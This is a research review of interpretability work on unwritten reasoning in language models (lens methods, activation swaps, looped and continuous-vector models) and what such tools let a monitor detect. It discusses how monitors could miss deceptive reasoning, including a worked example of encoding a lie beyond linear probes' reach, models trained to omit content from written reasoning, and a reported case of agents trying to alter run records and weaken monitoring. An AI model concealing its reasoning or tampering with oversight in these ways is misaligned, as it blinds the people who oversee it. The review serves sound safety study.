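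The steps are less distinct in the stretch where all three numbers rise together. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, may explain why. It found that the model adds 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that determines its last digit, 5. Combining them gives 95. If Opus 4.5 does something similar, each step in its chain may also combine several partial estimates, and a rough estimate of size would raise 21, 42 and 49 along with many other two-digit numbers.

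A model can calculate at a position where it isn't about to give the answer. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying out an unrelated sentence about a crooked painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successively higher layers, followed by the rest of the word. The model output only the copied sentence. Across many such trials, the target appeared in the lens in a substantial share of cases, more often in larger models, and almost never without the instruction. Because the model was told to calculate, the experiment shows that it can do so while copying unrelated text, but not that it does so unprompted.

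### Rhymes chosen in advance

A rhyming couplet is a convenient test of planning, because the last word of the second line has to fit both the rhyme and the words before it. A model could write the line one word at a time and look for a rhyme at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a rhyme before writing the line, though they had expected it to choose the rhyming word only at the line's end. They gave the model a line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They broke its activations down into features, which are directions that each tend to become active for one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that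 ended in "habit". When they also added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", although this no longer rhymed.

The later study used lens directions on a different couplet. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed from "coming" to "morning" because the model chose it with the rhyme already encoded. If the model had looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, the swap would have given "coming light".

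The researchers made this swap at every position, including the one just before "coming". The result therefore shows that a word two places ahead affects the next one, but not that the model chose the rhyme at the start of the line and kept it, because it might have chosen the same rhyme again at each position. The intervention on Claude 3.5 Haiku is better evidence on this point, because the features were active at the line break and changing them altered the whole line that followed.

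Attention at each later position can retrieve the rhyme from the line break, as with the gardener in the detective story. A monitor that read only the position where the rhyme appears would detect the plan too late to be useful.

Writing a line of verse requires a plan, but only a short one. Neither study shows a model planning a series of actions this way over hundreds of tokens, which a long-running deception would probably require.

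### Preparing for later tokens

A model may also store something at one position that helps at a later one without having learned to store it for that purpose. In 2024, Wu, Morris and Levine distinguished two ways a model could come to store information that helps later. In what they call pre-caching, training leads the model to compute things for later tokens that are no use for the next one. In what they call breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and some of it happens to be useful later.

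Ordinary training allows both. If a model predicts the wrong word at position 50, training adjusts every calculation that contributed to the error, including those at position 10 whose results attention retrieved. The computation at position 10 is therefore shaped partly by its effect on predictions 40 tokens later. Wu and colleagues blocked this effect, so that errors at later positions no longer changed what the model computed at earlier ones. They call the result a myopic model. It can still retrieve information from earlier positions, but training never adjusts the computation there to make it more useful to later ones.

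If models rely on pre-caching, myopic training should make them much worse. Models trained on an artificial task designed to reward preparation showed clear signs of pre-caching. In small language models trained on ordinary text, myopic training did little harm, which suggests that most of what later positions use is breadcrumbs. But the harm grew with model size.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart in the couplet. A good guess at the rhyme also helps predict the first word of the second line, because "Prepared to face" leads to some endings more naturally than to others. So even a myopic model might encode "fight" at the line break. Myopia doesn't explain the number 9 in the middle of "crookedly", since the number doesn't help the model spell the word.

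This matters for monitoring because pre-cached content, unlike breadcrumbs, doesn't have to be relevant to the current text. If pre-caching keeps growing with scale, it will be harder to infer what a model has stored from the current text. But the models in this experiment were tiny by today's standards, and it isn't known how far the trend continues.

### Harder problems without deeper computation

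Csordás and colleagues looked for the same kind of step-by-step work in Llama models and didn't find it. If the models did later steps in higher layers, problems with more steps would use more layers.

The researchers first examined single prompts in Llama 3.1 8B. At each position and layer, they replaced the residual vector with an average one that carried no information about the prompt, and measured how much the answer changed. This shows how late in the network the model still uses each token. If the model worked through (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in order, it would need the 4 and the 17 in early layers but could leave the final 7 until much later. The researchers did not find this pattern. In arithmetic, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the network and very little after that. A gradient-based method gave the same result. For a two-hop question the pattern was "somewhat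 less clear", but the second half of the network again seemed to contribute little.

They then tested many problems with a summary number that they call the depth score. If e(l) is the importance of layer l, measured by how much skipping it affects later positions, the score is

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l).

The score is the average layer number, weighted by importance, and it rises if the model relies more on its higher layers. The researchers computed it for math problems of varying difficulty from the MATH dataset and for questions that chain varying numbers of facts from the MQuAKE dataset, with 20 examples for each difficulty level or number of facts. The score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of facts. Hu and colleagues' later study of Qwen 2.5 also found no increase in depth for harder problems, so the result isn't specific to Llama.

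Csordás and colleagues conclude that the models put every problem through the same process of fixed length. On this view, models need a written chain of thought to do the composition that their layers don't.

If this is true of models in general, the spider and the 21 are exceptions. But the measurements could miss short chains. Suppose that in an 80-layer model, each of the first 40 layers has an importance of 1 and each of the others 0.1. The depth score is then 24.1. If a harder question made the model use layers 41 to 44 for an extra step, raising the importance of each to 1, the score would rise only to 25.5. Variation among 20 examples could easily hide a difference that small.

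The score also counts only effects on later positions. In the arithmetic example from Opus 4.5, the steps took place at the last position before the answer and mainly affected the next token. Skipping those layers would change the answer but might have little effect on anything after it. MATH poses another difficulty because its solutions include the working. If a model processes such a solution, a harder problem means more written steps but doesn't require more unwritten ones.

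The staircase could also be missing even if the model works step by step. By the middle of the network, attention may have copied all the numbers to the last position, where higher layers could still process them one step at a time. The original tokens would then stop mattering at about the same depth, whether or not the later layers worked in steps. In Opus 4.5, the three numbers separated at 71% depth, well above the middle. This explanation fits Llama 3.1 70B less well, because its late layers hardly depended on each other in the ten problems researchers used to test this.

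One of Csordás and colleagues' own results suggests that transformers can learn to use their depth. They trained models with 244 million parameters from scratch on mathematics problems, and in the examples they examined, these models used more layers for later steps. A Llama model that they only fine-tuned on such problems mostly didn't, so the transformer design alone doesn't explain why Llama failed to work in steps. The researchers suspect part of the cause is that language models have to predict every token in a text, including the questions, which can't be predicted exactly. Models that didn't have to predict the questions used more of their layers on the answers.

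### A second step that comes too late

Evidence from open models on two-hop questions, which chain two facts, is more mixed. In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested Llama 2 models on thousands of these questions. They found evidence of both steps in more than 80% of prompts for some kinds of question, but much less for others. Larger models were better at the first step, identifying the unnamed person or thing, but not clearly better at using it for the second.

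Biran and colleagues proposed a reason for this later the same year. In one of their examples, the model has to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The lower layers identify John Lennon at the end of the phrase that describes him, and higher layers then have to retrieve his wife's name. But a model stores facts in particular layers. If it identifies Lennon only above the layers that store facts about spouses, it can't go back to those layers in the same forward pass.

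They tested this by taking the residual vector from a higher layer, inserting it into a lower layer at the same position in a second run, and letting the model continue. In up to 66% of the questions that a model had answered wrongly, at least one such transfer produced the right answer. The model had done the first step but had too few useful layers left for the second. The 66% figure is generous because a question counted if any combination of source and destination layers worked, and with many combinations some will succeed by luck.

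These failures suggest that language models can't reliably combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps, but not that they never combine facts internally. A model that gradually refined its answer would give a rough version of the right answer if it ran short of layers, whereas these models fail because the second step can't start until the first has finished.

Opus 4.5 shows how tight the limit can be. In that model, 42 appeared about 8% of the depth after 21, with less than a quarter of the layers left. A chain with several more steps would have to start in much earlier layers or skip some steps.

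### Why the findings differ

Claude's intermediate results seem to cause its answers, Llama shows no sign of using more layers for harder problems, and open models often fail at the second step of two-step problems. The studies differ in so many ways that all three findings could be correct.

There is little evidence that scale, the most obvious difference between the models, explains the different results. The swap worked more often in Sonnet 4.5 than in Haiku 4.5, but no more often in Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of these models. Llama 3.1 70B isn't a small model, but it is older than the Claude models, and improvements in training could matter as much as size.

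The type of measurement probably explains more. A swap changes one known concept in a question that needs it, whereas skipping a layer removes everything the layer does and measures only the size of the overall effect. An intermediate result can control the answer even when it makes up a small part of the activation, as the split between the two parts of the averaged vectors showed, so it could move up several layers with almost no change in the overall numbers. Csordás and colleagues used the largest change over all positions and prompts, but even that gives little information about a small part of an update.

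Swapping one intermediate result for another can show that a path through the intermediate exists and can determine the answer, but not how many questions use such a path. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and replacing the model's representation of Texas with that of California changed the answer to Sacramento. They also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. The model apparently used both the intermediate step and a direct association, and for other questions the association may be enough.

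Several researchers have tried to remove such shortcuts. Yang and colleagues wrote questions in which the first thing named and the final answer were unlikely to have occurred together in training data. The best models could still chain the facts in about 80% of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but in only about 5% when it was a year. Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained models on invented facts, which could not have occurred together anywhere else. Models that had learned two such facts from separate documents could recall each one, but without written reasoning they combined them no better than chance. They could combine the two when one was a real fact.

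A single success rate for "two-hop reasoning" is rather meaningless, because the same model could work in steps with familiar concepts and fail completely with unfamiliar ones. Countries are among the most common subjects in any training set, and a model may have learned to encode them in a form that many later layers can use. They were also the category in which the swap worked best in Claude. An invented fact that appeared briefly in fine-tuning has no such advantage.

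Together, the swap experiments are strong enough to reject the view that layers only refine a guess at the next token. The changes from 8 to 6 and from "coming" to "morning" are hard to explain unless a later layer used a result from an earlier one. The evidence for long chains is much weaker, because nearly all the successful cases apart from Opus 4.5's arithmetic involve one intermediate step. Running the swap and the depth score on the same questions in one open model would help show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

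### Problems that models solve without writing

Experiments on activations need short questions with a known intermediate result. Researchers can test harder problems by looking only at the output, forbidding a model to write any working and finding the hardest problems it still solves. From this kind of test, AISI estimates that GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that would take a strong student 40 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for earlier models. 凤凰网科技 explains that these times estimate how difficult the problems are, not how long a model reasons.

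The difficulty rose almost sevenfold, but the number of sequential steps probably didn't, since OpenAI says the computational depth of its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A student's 40 minutes include false starts and writing, while a model may recognize the type of problem at once or try several approaches in parallel. Astra may therefore do more in each layer or need fewer steps. The test can't distinguish these possibilities because it records only whether the answer is right.

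OpenAI studied the causes by tracking two abilities through the development of its models. The first was reasoning without a chain of thought, which improved with better text prediction and some changes to the architecture. The second was controlling what the chain of thought contains, which was affected by factors including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its output, and training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls both imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor.

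AISI tested this control by telling models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models omit content in normal use, without such instructions. Control over the text matters more as models get better at reasoning without writing, because a model gains little by omitting a step that it can't carry out unless it writes it down.

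According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a marked fall in how well monitors can follow the reasoning of its model Astra. Some of OpenAI's agents had tried to alter the records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their written reasoning remained transparent in those cases. METR, an independent AI evaluator, found no evidence that a model had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

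Taylor and colleagues write that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI sees no sign that this trend will reverse by itself. It still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. The second condition depends directly on how much a model can do before it has to write something down.

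## Models built to loop or to reason in vectors

The number of layers in an ordinary language model limits how many unwritten steps it can take in sequence. Researchers have built two kinds of model that avoid this limit. Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, run the same layers several times before producing a token. Continuous-thought models feed a vector from the last layer back into the first, instead of the written word that an ordinary model would feed back.

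Looped models also provide a test of the refinement view. If layers are readable because they keep improving one estimate in one format, a model that applies the same layers repeatedly should be the easiest to read.

### One block, run many times

Huginn is a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, introduced by Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has only eight layers. The first two (the prelude, P) turn the text x into vectors e. The middle four form a block, R, that the model runs r times, and the last two (the coda, C) prepare the output:

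e = P(x)

s(0) = random noise

s(i) = R(e, s(i − 1)), for i from 1 to r

p = C(s(r)).

With 32 rounds, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Whoever runs the model chooses the number of rounds, r. In training, Geiping and colleagues drew r at random, with an average of 32, and sent the error signal back through only the last eight rounds.

The block receives e in every round, along with its own previous output. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which has to use the data at every step. Each layer of the refining machine also needs the number 49, so the machine's starting point hardly matters. If it started at 100 instead of 0, it would still come within 0.05 of 49 after ten steps. Huginn starts from noise so that it learns to reach the same result from any starting point.

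Ouro, another family of looped models, receives the text only once, at the start. Its 2.6-billion-parameter version runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times. During training, Ouro's developers applied the unembedding after every round and penalized wrong predictions there, whereas Huginn's developers scored only the output after the last round.

### Looking for steps in Huginn

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Huginn sums such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to answer immediately and ran the block 16 times. They read every layer with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which sends the vector through the model's last two layers before the unembedding.

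The rank of Huginn's answer swung up and down in every round, when it should have climbed smoothly if the model were improving one estimate in a common format. At the block's fourth layer, the logit lens gave words like "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave digits for the same vector. At the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly numbers and the coda lens gave words like "clarification".

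Lu and colleagues then looked for intermediate results. In 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works in steps should reach 6 before 7. Across 67 sums that Huginn got right, the intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly in the first few rounds, with the final answer ahead. In most examples, the intermediate result overtook the final answer around the sixth round, and the researchers didn't explain why. They found little evidence of a hidden chain of thought but didn't rule one out.

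This test could provide only weak evidence, because every number it tracked was a single digit, and a model that merely expects a digit will raise all ten of them together. The researchers also didn't change any activations to see what the model used. Still, Huginn's scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are consistent with their conclusion. Without written working, its accuracy rose from 3.1% with four rounds to 4.9% with 32, and more rounds didn't help. With written working, it reached 25% to 38%, depending on how strictly one grades the answer's format.

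A later five-week project by von Busch (2026) also found that the choice of lens affects what can be read in Huginn. But in arithmetic and logic tasks, the decoded answers sometimes changed from wrong to right over the rounds. This preliminary result is compatible with Lu and colleagues' findings, because an answer can improve from round to round whether the model is working through steps or collecting separate clues.

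### Why one lens isn't enough

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the swings. In Huginn and two of the three other models studied, the state after each layer of the block settles as the rounds go by, but each layer has its own resting point, so the vector travels around a cycle. The fourth layer's output in round 10 is much like its output in round 9, but it can be quite different from the third layer's output in round 10. In most of these models, each round roughly repeats the stages that an ordinary model goes through once.

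Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found that the Jacobian lens also needs adapting. Fitted to Ouro's final output in the usual way, it showed punctuation throughout the first three rounds. A separate lens for the end of each round worked much better. On a prompt about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, these lenses showed words like "boots" and "footwear" in the first round and "Italy", which the prompt doesn't mention, in the second. In Huginn, each lens worked only for the last two rounds or so before the state it was fitted to. But lenses fitted to different rounds of Huginn were almost identical, so a monitor could fit one and reuse it.

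They also checked how often the plain logit lens's top word was the one the model went on to write:

| Model | Where they read it | Top word matches the output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model | Layers 8 to 40 of 64 | At most 9% |
| Huginn | Throughout the repeated block | 15–25% |
| Ouro 2.6B | In the middle of a round | 1–7% |
| Ouro 2.6B | At the end of a round | 64–71% |

Ouro is readable where its training applied the unembedding, but not in the middle of its rounds, which suggests that looping itself does not make a model readable. Huginn's training also put some pressure toward readability on every round, because the number of rounds was random and any round might be the last.

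Wang and Reid also swapped encoded concepts, as Anthropic did with the spider and the ant. In the ordinary Qwen model, the swap changed the answer to match the new concept in 42% of trials, close to the rate for Claude on the same kind of question. In Ouro, it worked in 38% of trials when they swapped the concept in each of the last three rounds, but in only 21% when they did so in the second round alone. In the failed trials, the later rounds recomputed the original concept from the prompt.

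Huginn seems to recompute its results too. When Wang and Reid replaced e with the vectors of a different prompt partway through, Huginn gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the change came at round 12 of 16. So when "Tokyo" stayed readable from the second or third round to the last, for a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, the model seems to have been recomputing the answer rather than storing it. Both models recover from an altered state much as the refining machine does when someone overwrites its running number. If someone tried to remove a harmful intention from such a model in one round, it might return in the next.

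### Repeating a step without refining an answer

The test assumed that repeating the same layers amounts to refinement. It needn't, as the example of the three doubling layers showed.

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small models to repeat one step, each time starting from the previous result. Each model got a starting point, a number of hops and a shuffled list of arrows linking 16 points in a circle, and had to name the point reached after that many hops. A looped model ran the same four layers eight times. Probes on its activations found the points along the route in the right order, a few layers apart. In an ordinary 32-layer model that had also learned a four-hop version, the probes found no point after the start in the first 25 layers, then found all of them between layers 26 and 30.

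The looped model also used these points. The researchers replaced its state in one run with its state from another run that had the same circle but a different start, and the model then finished the other run's route. This always worked in two of the three trained copies once they made the swap after the second round, and in the third once they made it after the sixth.

This is the best evidence that looping can make one kind of reasoning, composition, easier to follow. But ordinary models can show the same pattern. When Sesodia and colleagues also trained the 32-layer model to predict the answer from layers 8, 16 and 24, the copies that learned the task showed the points in order too. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that Lu and colleagues may have found so little in Huginn partly because they used only lenses. In the small looped models, probes usually found the steps, but the logit lens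 followed all of them in only one trained copy for each number of rounds. These models had at most 26 million parameters, and their task had exactly one correct point at every step, so the results may be quite different for natural language.

A model also doesn't always advance by the same amount each round. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, found that one model advanced one point per round on some routes and two on others. They then trained linear maps that altered only the vectors entering a round. With the layers unchanged, one map made the model advance one point in 99.6% of cases, and another made it advance two in 98.2%. A monitor that knows only the weights and the number of rounds therefore can't tell how far the model has got.

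On ordinary text, much of what the later rounds do looks more like refinement. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) examined eight models. In six, 76 to 89% of answer tokens already had their final top prediction after the first round. Huginn was slower, with a third of tokens settled after one round and 90% only after eight to eleven rounds. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (Luo and Yu, 2026) similarly describes answers in Huginn and Ouro that stay the same while the scores behind them keep changing.

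As with deleted layers, these averages can hide the few tokens that matter most. Extra rounds also don't always improve the estimate. Versions of Ouro tuned for reasoning mostly predicted the next word of a prompt best after one or two rounds and got worse with more.

### Vectors in place of words

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, a design from Meta researchers that keeps a model's layers unchanged but changes what it carries from one forward pass to the next. After reading the question, the model computes its final vector h as usual. It then uses h directly as the embedding at the next position, instead of turning it into a word, and runs all its layers again. It repeats this a fixed number of times before returning to writing text.

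A written token limits the model to one of the embeddings in its vocabulary, whereas h can be any vector. With six such vectors, a 12-layer model runs seven forward passes, or 84 layers in sequence, before it answers.

Hao and colleagues began with a model that wrote out its reasoning, then replaced the written steps with vectors, one more step at each stage of training. They scored the model only on how well it predicted the remaining text, so the training rewarded vectors that helped with that prediction and didn't require them to encode the sentences they replaced.

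*CODI* (2025) keeps a closer tie to written reasoning. One model learns to solve problems both in words and in vectors, by minimizing

L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_KD.

The first term scores the model's written solutions, and the second scores its answers after latent reasoning. The third moves an activation near the answer in the latent version closer to the matching activation in the written version. The constants α, β and γ weight the three terms.

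### Whether the vectors do anything

Hao and colleagues argued that a Coconut vector can hold several possible next steps at once, so the model searches many paths in parallel. On ProsQA, a logic test with many misleading paths, Coconut got 97% right, compared with 77.5% for a model that wrote out its reasoning.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) retrained both designs on GPT-2 Small and made the models answer early. On ProsQA and a second logic test, the models usually gave the same answer with no latent vectors as with all of them. Models with written reasoning needed 92% of their steps on ProsQA and 46% on the other test. Coconut may still search when it has all its vectors, but it doesn't need that search to score well, so its advantage could come from the training. On arithmetic word problems, the latent models needed about half to two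 thirds of their vectors.

Another team compared three ways of answering within one model, a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B with six latent steps. It solved 36.7% of GSM8K problems when answering directly, 41.6% with latent vectors and 42.1% with written reasoning. The vectors helped nearly as much as written reasoning, but the benefit was modest, and there was none on common-sense questions.

### Numbers in the third and fifth vectors

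The same researchers then looked for intermediate results in three-step problems. In one problem, a team of 3 people recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 others. The steps give 8, 16 and 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth, and other problems followed the same pattern.

To check whether the model used these numbers, the researchers replaced vectors with averages of vectors from other problems. Replacing the third or fifth vector noticeably lowered accuracy if the other problems had a different intermediate value, but had no effect if they had the same one. At the other positions, neither replacement affected accuracy. Even random vectors in the last two positions didn't lower it. When the researchers put a different value into the fifth vector, the model sometimes gave the answer that fit the new value, although the prompt still supported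 the old one.

The researchers also removed the specific numbers from the model's activations on the prompt, which brought accuracy close to zero. Restoring the latent vectors raised it to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Vectors from unrelated problems with the same two intermediate values worked just as well. These two values therefore seem to be most of what the vectors contribute, but the model also does much of the calculation from the prompt.

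Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for complete solutions on a larger scale. They took the logit lens's top ten words at each latent vector and worked backwards from the correct answer, checking whether the numbers needed for each step appeared earlier or were given in the question. They found a full valid solution for 93% of Coconut's correct answers and 71% of CODI's, compared with 36% and 24% for wrong answers. When they searched for solutions to other problems instead, they found them at most 7% of the time. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because another problem's solution often needs numbers that the question doesn't contain.

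The method worked less well on longer problems. For Coconut, it found 99% of two-step solutions but only 38% of five-step ones. It also needs the right solution beforehand, which a monitor looking for an unexpected plan wouldn't have.

Some of this readability may come from the written reasoning the models learned from. In the Llama experiment, the final answer never appeared in the latent vectors, and the written solutions used in training also left out the last step. If a model learned to reason in vectors purely from rewards, with no written examples, its training would do less to keep its intermediate results close to words.

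### A probe for misaligned latent reasoning

A monitor may not need to decode the vectors if it can recognize a bad kind of reasoning. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) tested this on a Coconut-style version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, using 12,000 short social situations. The model was artificial, built so that its latent reasoning could head towards an immoral action while its answer stayed moral. In that condition, 91.7% of its answers were moral, compared with 94.2% normally, so a text monitor would have had little evidence of the immoral reasoning.

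Ramjee trained a linear probe for each of six latent vectors on cases where misaligned reasoning led to immoral answers and aligned reasoning led to moral ones, then tested the probes on cases where both kinds of reasoning led to moral answers. The probes were 89.4% accurate at the first vector, 71.2% at the fourth and 58.3% at the sixth, compared with 50% for guessing. Ramjee interprets the decline as a sign that misaligned reasoning begins early and then gives way to the acceptable answer, and recommends monitoring the first vectors.

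A simpler explanation is that the probe detected traces of an artificial cue. In both sets of cases, the prompts that produced misaligned reasoning contained such a cue and the others did not. Its traces would probably also be strongest just after the prompt and fade later. Adding a cue that doesn't affect the reasoning would help tell the two explanations apart. Until someone does that, the result shows that a probe can distinguish the two conditions in a tiny model, but not that it detects bad intentions. Probes on ordinary models can have the same problem.

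### Frontier models

The looped language models that research groups have released are small, with 1 to 3.5 billion parameters according to Olszowiec and colleagues. The compute and memory that looping requires are one obstacle to larger ones. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that every extra round takes another full pass through the block, and that in standard implementations the memory for attention's keys and values grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

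The leading companies mostly keep their architectures secret, so it is hard to establish whether any frontier model uses either design. In models with published weights, Sheffield and colleagues found that serial depth mostly followed the number of layers, which suggests that looping is not common among them. OpenAI has said that its current models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's computational depth. If that counts all the computation between one written token and the next, those models are unlikely to use long chains of latent vectors, since six vectors would multiply the depth by seven.

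However, the statement doesn't exclude looping. Huginn runs 132 layers in sequence at 32 rounds, only 1.4 times as many as GPT-3. A company could build a looped model with fewer distinct layers and stay within the limit.

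## From the structure of the computation to what a monitor can read

Suppose a company wants an alarm that goes off when its model is about to deceive a user. The model may not write its reasoning down, so the alarm has to work from the activations. For that to succeed, six things have to be true:

1. Whatever a later layer uses passes through the residual stream.
2. The stream holds it in a form that some tool can decode.
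3. The decoded form names what matters, such as the deception, and not only the next word.
4. The model uses what the tool decodes.
5. The tool can decode it early enough for someone to act.
6. All of this also holds for behaviour that the model has practised many times in training.

The architecture guarantees the first. The other five are claims about trained models, and any of them can fail while the rest hold. If each held independently in 90% of cases, the alarm would work in only 59% of cases.

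### What passes between the layers

Layers exchange results only through the residual stream, so anything a later layer uses from an earlier one must have been in the stream at some position. The same is true of models with several parallel streams, except that there are more vectors to inspect.

The guarantee covers what passes between layers, not what happens inside one. If a single feed-forward network completes a calculation, only the result reaches the residual stream. It also covers only what the model is currently computing. A disposition to lie about a subject can remain in the weights, with no trace in the activations, until the subject comes up in a text.

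A monitor still has to find the right vector, and a 60-layer model that reads 1,000 tokens produces 60,000 of them. If the layers only refine a prediction, the monitor can ignore most of these, because the upper layers at the latest position contain the best estimate. If the layers compose, a result could be at any position, and it has to stay in the stream only from the layer that writes it to the last layer that uses it. In a model that does both, reading the upper layers at the latest position is enough to learn what the model will write, but may miss how it got there. Most of Anthropic's measurements on Claude sampled 25 layers, so they could have missed a result that lasted for only a layer or two.

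### Present in the stream but hard to decode

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that a sublayer may multiply the residual stream by a matrix and then compute a complicated function of the result. Lenses and most probes do little more than the multiplication, so later layers can use information that these tools can't extract.

For example, a model could use the signs of two numbers, x and y, to record whether it is lying, with equal signs for a lie and opposite signs for the truth. A lie is then (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the truth is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The two points in each pair average to (0, 0), and no threshold on a weighted sum of x and y separates lies from the truth. But a later layer can separate them with only two neurons. One computes x + y, the other computes −x − y, and each outputs its result if positive and 0 otherwise. Their outputs add up to 2 for a lie and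 0 for the truth.

The documented failures are less extreme. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B lists of examples and asked it for antonyms or French translations. When they replaced the whole vector at the question word with the vector for a different word, the model gave the new word's answer in 80% of antonym pairs and 88% of translations, but when they swapped only the words' J-lens directions, it did so in at most 1%. The vector contained the word, but not along the direction that the lens had for it.

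Words with more dictionary senses tended to do worse. "Flat" has 24 senses in the WordNet database, and "decorative" has one. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to the lens's averaging, which keeps only what a word does consistently across contexts. Names mean much the same thing in every context, and swaps of country names worked in 73% of pairs. A monitor for deception would need many words with several senses, such as "lie", "plant" and "cover".

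Part of the problem is probably this particular lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a successor that sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. The weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The new lens found intermediate results more reliably than the original, though Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. It still uses a single matrix for each layer, so it couldn't decode the two signs in the example either.

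Refinement makes decoding fairly easy. One readout works throughout the network if the layers share a format, though each layer needs its own translator if the format changes from layer to layer. Under composition, only the layer that writes a result and the layers that use it have to share a format, so two layers could pass a result in almost any code. But a standard format is more efficient if dozens of layers may need the result, and the J-lens directions seem to be close to such a format in Claude.

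*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the next feed-forward network responded roughly ten times as strongly to a J-lens vector as to a random direction. It responded about as strongly to the directions that individual neurons write as to random ones. The tenfold figure is only approximate because the researchers fed in each direction by itself, which is not how the network normally receives its input.

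A small group of attention heads also copies J-lens directions from one position to another. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads that did this best, the model's ability to report a concept they had injected into the user's message fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce it. In a model that mixes refinement and composition, a lens may therefore show the results that many layers share but miss those that pass between only a few.

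### Counting characters without numbers

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that a token's score in the J-lens rises with the dot product of the token's direction and the activation. The lens therefore checks the activation against a fixed list of directions, one per token, and that list may not include what matters.

If the layers only refine a prediction of the next token, a monitor that decodes them would find only that prediction. It might show that an agent was about to type "delete", but not whether the agent was tidying up or destroying evidence. If the layers instead compute intermediate results that later layers use, a monitor might reveal more, because a motive computed on the way to "delete" would be one of those results. If the layers do both, predictions and intermediate results could appear at different depths. But a model can also base its output on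 something that never appears as a word at any depth.

Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated this with eleven passages whose lines all broke at about the same width. In one task, Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the passage, which requires tracking how many characters a line contains. In the second, it had to state that number, and in the third, it had to give only the number's first letter. It did all three correctly on nearly every trial.

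When asked for the number for one passage, the model answered 46, and the lens showed numbers at twenty positions in the prompt. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties changed the answer to 65. In the first-letter task, the lens showed numbers at even more positions, and the same swap changed the answer from F to S. When the model only continued the passage, the lens showed no numbers, and the swap did not change where the line broke.

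The count determined the output in all three tasks, so it was somewhere in the model each time. But it entered the J-space only when the model had to state it or do something further with it. A monitor that relied on the lens would not have detected the count that controlled the line break.

A probe can sometimes detect a property that the lens misses. The researchers built probes for properties such as past tense from the part of the activations outside the J-space. A past-tense sentence raised the tense probe's reading by six standard deviations, although "past" stayed far down the lens's list. They also told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python. This raised "python" in the lens but barely moved the Python probe, which responded strongly to real Python code. The lens seems to show what the model has been set to consider, while the probe shows how it has classified the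 text.

### How much the J-space covers

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance of Sonnet 4.5's activations, and 6 to 7% for single concepts. Variance doesn't measure importance, so it doesn't follow that a monitor using the lens misses at least 90% of what the model is doing.

Suppose one number in the stream is always either −10 or 10, another is either −1 or 1, and the later layers use only the second. The second number then accounts for about 1% of the variance but all of the influence on those layers. Similarly, when researchers swapped the intermediate results of two-hop questions, the small part inside the J-space produced most of the effect.

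The other 90% is still relevant despite that result, because it contains whatever determines the line breaks. The swap experiments also started from concepts with one-word names, the kind the J-lens is best at finding. The variance figures don't measure coverage. To measure it, one would have to list the things that matter for safety without using the lens, then count how many of them the lens shows.

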